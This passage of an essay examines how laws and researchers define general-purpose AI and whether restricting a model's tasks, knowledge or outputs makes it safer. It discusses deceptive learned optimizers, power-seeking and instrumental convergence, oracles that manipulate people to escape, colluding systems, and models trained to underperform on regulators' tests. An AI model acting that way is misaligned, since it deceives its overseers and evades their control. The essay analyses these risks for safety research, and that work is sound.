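Regulators could instead test how broad a model's abilities are. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this. Hernández-Orallo, who devised the test for whether two tasks share a solution, is a co-author. The study was written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. It does not represent the Commission's position, but the Commission has said it may use benchmarks in the future.

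Burden and colleagues started with 14 abilities, including navigation, planning and social interaction, and chose the four that they considered most relevant:

- attention and search, such as finding the relevant sentence in a long document
- comprehension and expression
- learning and abstraction, such as inferring a rule from examples
- quantitative and logical reasoning

They recommend a collection of more than 16,000 questions from existing tests. A language model rates how much each question demands of each ability. The score for an ability is the level of demand at which the tested model succeeds half the time. If a model correctly answers 60% of level-4 logic questions and 30% of level-5 ones, its score for logic is about 4.3. To keep other weaknesses from affecting this score, the tester leaves out questions that demand more of another ability than of logic.

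Burden and colleagues also want to relate the levels to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could solve a level-3 question and one in 100,000 a level-5 question. Testing enough people to check the higher levels directly would be impractical, so they suggest estimating those levels from easier questions. The results would also depend on which people took part.

A regulator then has to turn the four scores into a single yes or no. It could average them or require a minimum score in some number of domains. The choice of average matters for a model with uneven abilities. If a model scores 5, 5, 5 and 1, the arithmetic mean is 4.0, while the geometric and harmonic means, which give more weight to the low score, are 3.3 and 2.5.

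In trials on 15 language models, however, the choice of average made little difference. GPT-4o, for example, scored 3.90, 3.87 and 3.84 on the three means. The threshold mattered much more. By the averages Burden and colleagues report, eight models pass at a threshold of 3.5, four at 4.0 and only OpenAI's o1 at 4.5, whichever mean the regulator uses. GPT-4o falls slightly below 4.0 in these results, although they describe that threshold as including it.

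Requiring a minimum score in every domain excluded more models than requiring it in most domains, and small changes to this rule changed how several models were classified. Burden and colleagues suggest that requiring the minimum score in three out of four domains might be reasonable, but they leave the final rule and threshold to the authorities.

These trials barely test whether the method can separate narrow models from general ones, because all 15 models tested were language models with fairly even abilities. Including a transcription or chess model would have made a better test, and would also have shown whether the choice of average matters for the uneven models it is supposed to identify.

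The proposed procedure would exclude many specialized models before any testing, because it rejects models that cannot take instructions for a flexible range of tasks. Examples count as instructions, though, so TabPFN might pass this stage. The tester would then need versions of the questions written as tables. A narrow output can also make testing difficult. Burden and colleagues point out that a model whose output is limited to one bit might be able to show logical reasoning only by answering multiple-choice questions.

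The trials offer some evidence about compute. A DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters averaged 3.68, slightly more than the 3.63 of a Llama model with 90 billion. This is not a direct comparison of compute, which depends on the amount of training data as well as on model size. Within each family, larger models generally scored higher, so compute is still informative, but the training method can make a large difference.

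Testing also raises problems that a compute threshold avoids. A developer who wants to escape regulation could train a model to do badly on the test. A model may also be able to do more with a calculator or web search than without them, so the regulator has to decide which tools to allow.

### Averages over many tasks

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines a model's generality as its expected performance on a task drawn from a wide distribution, rather than its performance on a few chosen basic abilities. The result depends heavily on who chooses the distribution. If 90% of the tasks are translation, a perfect translation model that can do nothing else scores 0.9.

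Dhar and colleagues also argue that an average hides important differences, because one model may fail only on hard problems while another fails unpredictably on easy ones. They adopt a second measure, Γ = 1/S, which depends on how a model's successes spread over levels of difficulty:

S² = ∫(h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh.

Here ψ(h) is the success rate on tasks of difficulty h, and h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks that the model solves. Suppose tasks are spread evenly across difficulties from 0 to 10. One model solves everything up to 5 and nothing harder, and another solves half the tasks at every level. Both average 50%, but Γ is 0.31 for the first and 0.15 for the second, so the more predictable model counts as about twice as general.

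A regulator who relied on Γ alone would classify some very limited models as highly general. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has a Γ of 3.46, more than ten times that of the model that reaches difficulty 5.

### Why the laws leave out solution variety

Neither law's definition depends on how many different procedures a model's tasks require. One reason is that developers need to know early whether a law applies to them. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by January 2027. The department must aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training if possible, and that outsiders can verify. The Commission also wanted conditions that are "simple to check".

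Solution variety meets none of these requirements. Two honest experts could count very different numbers of policies and algorithms for the same model. Both counts require a description of the task, but a company that releases a general model can't know everything its customers will use it for. Burden and colleagues face a milder version of this problem. They note that "task" could mean a broad domain or a specific type of problem, as long as the regulator adjusts the meaning of "wide range" to match.

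The laws also have different aims from the proposal to prevent learned optimizers. The Commission justifies its documentation rules partly by noting that many other companies build products on general-purpose models and need to understand what the models can do. For example, a hospital that buys a model needs to know whether it can summarize patient records reliably, and has less need to know how many internal procedures it uses.

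Measuring a model's range by its training compute makes the rules much easier to follow. A developer who plans to train a small text model with 10²² operations can usually tell in advance that the EU's rules for general-purpose models will not apply. If the rules instead tested for solution variety, the developer might have to pay for a research project to find out.

The disadvantage of these definitions is that it is hard to infer how a model works from its legal category. A chess model falls outside both definitions regardless of how much computation was used to train it, even though networks trained on chess show signs of looking ahead. A language model that answers common questions about cooking, tax and sport from memory, without needing to search, could fall within the EU's definition.

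## Which definition each safety argument needs

A safety argument that works for one kind of narrow task can fail for another. The table compares the tasks from the earlier sections. Coding here means writing a program that passes tests, not acting as an agent on a computer.

| Task | Input domain | Output format | Objective | Policy count | Algorithm count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with one fixed function | Narrow | Narrow: one number | Narrow: accuracy | 1 | 1 |
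| Regression with a new function in each input | Narrow | Narrow: one number | Narrow: accuracy | Unlimited | 1 for linear functions |
| Satisfiability | Narrow in form, broad in subject | Narrow: one bit | Narrow: correctness | 2 if a policy is an answer, vast if it is a solution | 1, or several under a time limit |
| Chess | Narrow | Narrow: one move | Narrow: winning | Enormous | As low as 1 |
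| Translation | Broad | Narrow: one text in a given language | Narrow but imprecise: quality | Practically unlimited | Uncertain, probably low |
| Coding | Broad | Narrow: program text | Narrow but imprecise: passing the tests | Practically unlimited | Very high for the programs, uncertain for the system |

Every task in the table has a narrow output format and a narrow objective, so neither measure distinguishes a rent calculator from a system that can write a chess engine. The policy count is high for almost every task except regression with one fixed function. Only coding clearly requires many algorithms. Input domain varies independently of the other measures. Chess and translation both have huge policy counts and probably require few algorithms, but a chess system takes only board positions as input, while a translation system takes almost any text.

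### Fewer policies, fewer learned optimizers

The proposal to prevent learned optimizers by restricting tasks relies on defining narrowness by solution variety. It assumes that training favors a search procedure when a task requires many distinct policies, as in the toy model. It also assumes that a learned optimizer may pursue the wrong criterion. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a system trained to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. During training, reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same score. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, a system that had learned to seek red things would competently search for those objects instead of the doors.

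A one-bit output and an objective limited to accuracy don't prevent this. NeuroSAT had both and still appeared to search for solutions.

The proposal's main weakness is that a low policy count may not be enough. Training on a single long maze could still produce a general maze-solver if the training process strongly favors short descriptions. But this bias may be weaker in neural networks than in evolution. Hubinger and colleagues note that evolution selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly, so a complicated brain has to grow from a compact set of instructions. Gradient descent has no such bottleneck because it adjusts each parameter directly. A similar bottleneck could appear if developers trained a system to design networks for many different problems.

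Penalizing long computations might also discourage search. Hubinger and colleagues speculate that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem can be an optimizer. This is somewhat plausible because a circuit has no loops, so every extra step of a search takes more gates. If the conjecture also holds for neural networks, a strong enough penalty on computation could prevent learned optimizers regardless of the policy count. But these replies concern the training method and the network, so a developer who restricts only the task can't rely on them.

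### Bounded objectives and the pursuit of power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some subgoals would help with a wide range of final goals. Whatever an AI system is trying to achieve, it may do better if it stays running, keeps its goals unchanged, becomes more intelligent, improves its technology and acquires resources. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence, and it is a common reason to expect advanced AI to seek power.

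Drexler replies that these subgoals are useful only if the final goal extends far enough into the future. A translation system whose goal ends with the current sentence gains nothing from owning more computers next year. Drexler also uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. If so, even a superintelligent system could have a goal that ends with the current sentence.

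This argument needs the definition based on the objective. Drexler gives the example of a system with internet access and the objective of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet that a company's shares will fall and then crash a power grid to make them fall. Restricting the system to text would not remove the incentive, since it could send the harmful commands as text.

But an objective can cover only the output and still be open-ended. Drexler recalls an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky: a system with the sole goal of playing the best possible game of chess turns all the resources it can reach into chess-playing machinery. This goal is open-ended because "best possible" puts no limit on the effort, even though the game is limited in subject and duration.

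Giving a task a deadline doesn't remove the incentive to keep acting. Suppose a robot's objective is to maximize the probability that a water tank is full at 6 p.m. The tank is equally likely to be full or not, and its gauge is wrong 1% of the time. One reading of "full" raises the probability to 99%, and a second independent reading raises it to 99.99%. The probability never reaches 100%, so the robot always has some reason to check again, install another gauge or add more water.

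A task-limited goal is one that a system can satisfy completely with limited time, space and effort. For a robot filling a tank, the goal could be to find a plan with at least a 95% chance of success, carry it out and stop. This removes the incentive to keep improving the odds, but the robot could still fill the tank by flooding the building. The goal therefore also needs limits on effort and side effects. Drexler expects strong optimization to be safer when the objective penalizes resource use and effects outside the task.

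A harder case is a service whose output is a plan. In a LessWrong discussion of Rohin Shah's summary of Drexler's report, Wei Dai asked what would stop a bounded planning service from proposing to cure cancer by a method that causes human extinction. The service would stop once it had delivered the plan, but the plan could include deceiving anyone who might interfere. Shah replied that the dangerous subgoals would belong to the plan, not the service, which should make them easier to find and fix, but he admitted he couldn't clearly explain why. His reply also assumes that somebody checks the plan, while Dai was imagining developers who had removed that step so that machines could carry out plans directly.

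What a trained model does can also differ from the objective developers used to train it. Next-word prediction is bounded in Drexler's sense, since each prediction ends with one word. Yet four years after the report, Drexler observed that language models can play the part of an agent with bounded goals or propose plans for world conquest, depending on the prompt. A bounded training objective therefore gives a model no reason to seek power to improve its score, but the model may still act like an agent that seeks power.

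### Keeping out knowledge of people

A system that knows nothing about people would find it hard to manipulate them. Similarly, a system that didn't know it was in training would have no reason to behave well only until training ended. Hubinger and colleagues consider this kind of deception one of the most dangerous possibilities, because a capable learned optimizer with the wrong objective could act as if it had the right one.

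They also suggest why knowledge of people might encourage learned optimizers. People often choose actions by comparing their likely results, so a system that predicts people has to reason about optimization, and it could then use the same machinery to optimize for itself. Predicting someone's decision might even require running a process similar to human judgment, "complete with internal motives" for preferring one option to another.

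These arguments depend on the input domain, especially the training data. Limiting what users can ask is not enough, because a model trained on the whole internet still contains information about people even if every question is about chemistry. STEM AI, the proposal to confine AI to science and mathematics, therefore restricts both the training data and the model's tasks.

Removing people from the data completely is difficult. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model of human behavior can be useful whenever people produced the training examples, even if no example mentions a person. A network that predicts amateurs' chess moves, for example, receives only board positions, but it will do better if it learns what amateurs tend to overlook. According to Drexler, discussions of superintelligence often make the worst-case assumption that such a system could infer a great deal about the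 world from very little information.

Limiting information could still make manipulation harder for a system of moderate ability, even if it would fail against one that could reconstruct what it wasn't told. Developers could train some models on physical simulations or automatically generated mathematics, which would contain fewer traces of human behavior than scientific papers do. Drexler suggests giving each system only the information relevant to its problem and no memory of earlier problems.

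The larger drawback of excluding knowledge of people is that such knowledge is also useful for safety. Drexler proposes training models to predict what people would approve of, using sources such as news, fiction, court records and moral philosophy. Other systems could consult these models before acting. A scientific AI without any knowledge of people could not recognize by itself that a cheap experiment would be cruel. Developers could put the knowledge in a separate system that reviews the AI's plans, but then only part of the combined system would lack it.

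### Limiting the possible answers

An oracle is an AI system that can act only by answering questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions: the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it values escape above everything else, and at least one possible message would persuade or trick people into releasing it. If such an oracle can send any message, it will send a message that gets it released.

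A low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that its developers believe are safe. They might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. At the extreme, the oracle answers a single question with yes or no. The safety argument depends on the output format, because the oracle may know everything about people and still have no way to send a persuasive message.

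But Armstrong and O'Rourke also need to restrict the objective. The oracle must maximize only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise, it could give a series of answers that are each harmless but together lead to its release.

Splitting a question among several oracles can create the same problem. Suppose developers are confident that any five-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. Each would choose from 32 safe messages, but nobody would have established that all 1,024 combinations are safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept this only if people can check and reward the first half before running the other oracle. The same concern applies to recovering a 40-variable solution from 41 yes-or-no answers.

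Drexler is more optimistic about using several systems. Systems have a harder time cooperating to deceive people when they have different knowledge and roles, especially if some of them earn rewards for exposing bad answers. A single critic that refuses to cooperate can reveal the deception.

Even one short answer can have a large effect if people act on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe an oracle that names the company whose shares will perform best over the next week. Its reward is

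R = (|L| − r)/(|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies on the list and r is the chosen company's eventual rank. With five companies, the reward is 1 for the best performer, 0.75 for the next and 0 for the worst. But if investors buy whatever the oracle names, its answer could turn a mediocre company into the winner. The oracle would then be determining the outcome instead of predicting it, even though it has only five possible answers.

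One proposal is to ask an oracle only questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it. For example, announcing which of five comets will pass closest to Earth won't change their paths. Restricting the output format limits how much information an oracle can send, but developers still have to consider what people will do with that information.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a counterfactual oracle, whose safety depends on its objective rather than on a short list of possible answers. On randomly chosen occasions, nobody sees the oracle's answer, and an automatic system later compares it with what happened and rewards accuracy. On all other occasions, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before people read the answer. Because it can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, it gains nothing by manipulating the reader.

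The disadvantage is that the oracle predicts what would happen if its answer stayed secret. In an experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, which changed when a prediction was published. A company that would have earned 6 without a prediction earned 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. The method also needs an automatic scoring system that the oracle can't manipulate.

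### Can narrow services compete?

These safety arguments have little practical use if developers have strong reasons to build something else. For Drexler's services to compete with a general agent, most work must divide into bounded tasks, and the services must work together at an acceptable cost.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. He doubts that much complex work can be divided cleanly. To write the critique, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He finds it hard to see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

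Ngo also argues that people use many of the same mental abilities for most tasks. If services need the same abilities, building those abilities into one system may take fewer resources. Separate services were at a disadvantage in the toy model for the same reason.

Even if the work can be divided, something has to combine the services. Ngo suggests that a service able to do this for any task would need broad knowledge of the world and very long episodes to carry out and monitor its plans. It would therefore lack the limits that were supposed to make the individual services safe. Perhaps this service could also be built from bounded services, but it would again be unclear whether the combination could compete.

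Shah raises a related objection from the history of deep learning. In computer vision and language processing, systems that learned a whole task came to outperform systems that people had divided into parts. Shah expected services to arrive before a unified general agent, but expected the agent to do better at most tasks once someone could build it.

General models have since strengthened the economic objection. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay on comprehensive AI services (CAIS) written more than four years after the report, argues that Drexler overlooked how much one model's training could benefit other tasks. In its hypothetical example, automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion, plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task. Automating 100 tasks would therefore cost $100 trillion with separate training and about $1.1 trillion with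 the general model.

According to the essay, some specialization is still likely because large general models cost more to run. A company may want a model with the widest possible abilities for a chief executive's work, but a smaller one for translation. Current translation systems are smaller, specialized models of this kind.

Drexler accepts much of this, and wrote in a retrospective on the report that language models significantly weaken, but do not eliminate, the argument that general agents would be too complex. Drexler also argued, however, that "general capabilities can support focused roles", since developers can use one general model for translation, medical questions and programming. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's more recent restatement, proposes directing even superintelligent abilities through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that pursue their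 own aims.

This reply preserves only part of the original case for narrow services. A service built on a general model can still have a bounded objective, so the argument about power-seeking may still apply. But training that model required many different solutions and exposed it to a lot of information about people, so developers can no longer argue that a low policy count prevented a learned optimizer from emerging, or that the system knows too little to manipulate anyone. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* also warns that a fault in one general model could spread to every service built from it. The insecure-code experiment shows that adapting a general model to a narrow role can cause misbehavior on other tasks.

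Competition could also make the objectives broader. Ngo imagines a chief executive who can no longer improve on the advice one AI system gives or the way another carries it out. The company might remove the executive, combine the systems and tell them to maximize shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it a more relevant threat than the others.

Drexler also argues that people could use advanced services to build defenses before anyone creates a dangerous general agent. Dai doubts there would be enough time, since people could use the same services to build such an agent as soon as possible. Shah thought building an agent with very long-term goals might require a further breakthrough, because existing training methods optimize over limited periods. The value of bounded services therefore depends partly on how hard it is to remove the bounds.

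### Robustness requires a causal model

Two mathematical results show that some kinds of breadth force a system to learn how its environment works, regardless of how its developers train it. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if a system with a fixed objective makes near-optimal decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Such a model includes both the probabilities of events and which events cause which.

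Suppose a program labels patients sick or healthy and scores a point for each correct label. It has no information about individual patients, and 20% of them are sick, so its best policy is to label everyone healthy. An outbreak then infects a randomly chosen fraction q of all patients. The share who are sick becomes q + 0.2(1 − q), which reaches 50% when q is 37.5%. An ideal program would switch its label at that point, so an observer who saw only the value of q at which it switched could calculate the original 20%.

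Changes can also reveal the direction of cause and effect. Suppose the program now receives data on whether each patient has a high temperature, which is normally a sign of the illness, and then a hot room raises everyone's temperature. The program should stop using temperature as evidence if the illness causes high temperature, but predict more sick patients if high temperature causes the illness. Data from ordinary days may fit both explanations, but a program that responds correctly to the change must distinguish them.

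Richens and Everitt's proof generalizes this idea. They mix different changes in varying proportions and find the proportions at which the best decision switches. These proportions are enough to recover the causal relations among all the variables that affect the score, except in a few finely balanced environments. If the system's decisions fall slightly short of optimal, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall.

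The theorem concerns the input domain, meaning the range of environments that the inputs can come from. The objective stays fixed and the output can be a single bit, as in the example, so a system can have a narrow objective and a narrow output and still need extensive causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt also show that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for other objectives in the same environment. A narrow objective limits how a system uses this knowledge during training, but the knowledge can still be useful for other purposes.

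This makes it harder to keep systems ignorant of people. If human behavior affects the score and the system must cope with any change in that behavior, the theorem implies that the system must learn the relevant causes. A protein model may not need to learn them, but a system that sets road tolls probably would.

The theorem assumes that the system can cope with changes to every relevant variable, including ones it can't observe, though it can know which change has occurred. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes would require only part of the causal model. Their theorem also assumes that decisions don't affect the environment, so it covers classification and regression but excludes chess and most agents. They expected to be able to remove this restriction, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper titled *Agents robust to distribution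 shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. "Mediation" means that decisions affect the score through their effects on the environment.

### Multi-step goals require a predictive model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals instead. A goal can be a sequence of steps or a choice between sequences. In one example, a robot can either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

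They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can always see the current state, and that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If p is the probability that an action in a given state leads to a particular next state, someone who can observe the agent's choices can calculate an estimate p̂ with

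|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.25 for goals of depth 10, 0.075 for depth 100 and 0.024 for depth 1,000. Long goals require an accurate model even if the agent often fails. At depth 1,000, the maximum error is 0.07 even for an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate.

The estimate comes from offering the agent a choice. Suppose a sticky lever works on 70% of pulls, and the agent will pull it ten times. The agent can press a red button and aim for at most k successes, or press a blue button and aim for more than k. The chance of at most six successes is 35%, so an ideal agent presses blue when k is 6. The chance of at most seven is 62%, so it presses red when k is 7. This switch from blue to red shows that the lever works about 70% of the time, without anyone having to ask the agent for an estimate.

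This result concerns both solution variety and the objective's time horizon. Different goals can require different policies, but the length of the goals matters more than how many there are. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal it must achieve immediately after its first action without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. For longer goals, their proof needs only a small set of n goals, not every goal of that length. Restricting a system to a few long projects might therefore limit its knowledge less than restricting it to many immediate tasks.

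Richens and colleagues also tested agents that did not meet their assumptions, training them in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, but the researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe. For agents that act partly at random, the proof requires δ to be below one half. Acting at random or seeing only part of the environment therefore doesn't let a capable agent avoid learning a model. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough, each offering a choice between only two sequences.

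Adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose the temperature and pressure in a boiler change together. An agent can learn to predict both from the boiler's previous state and its own actions, without knowing whether temperature affects pressure or the reverse. These predictions are enough to pursue many goals. But if an engineer holds the pressure constant, the agent needs to know which affects the other.

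Neither theorem shows that a system is a learned optimizer. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. An optimizer also needs a way to generate options and a criterion for choosing among them. But a system can use a world model to plan its actions, so a task that forces it to learn one also gives it much of what it would need for planning.

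### Would a data-fitting optimizer be dangerous?

The clearest evidence that requiring a variety of solutions favors general methods comes from regression, where a transformer switched from recalling functions to fitting new ones. Even if the transformer fits new functions by searching, it may not be the kind of optimizer that the safety arguments are about.

Hubinger and colleagues are particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and search procedures extend to the real world. A network that fits a line to rents, by contrast, compares possible slopes by their errors on a few numbers. If it learned the wrong criterion, such as one that ignores expensive flats, it would give bad estimates, but it would still have no reason to acquire resources or prevent its developers from switching it off, because neither would change the errors.

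The ability to fit data from examples in the input could still become dangerous in a broader system. A model could use such examples to learn which messages persuade people to send money. If it then chose the message with the highest predicted payment, fitting data would be one step in pursuing a goal. A system may also pursue the wrong goal without search, since the maze system could have just learned a habit of moving toward anything red. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

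For regression itself, the first answer is more convincing. The experiments suggest when training will produce a general method, but they don't suggest that adding functions gives a model any goal beyond predicting the next number. To have such a goal, the model would need a criterion that covers events outside the dataset.
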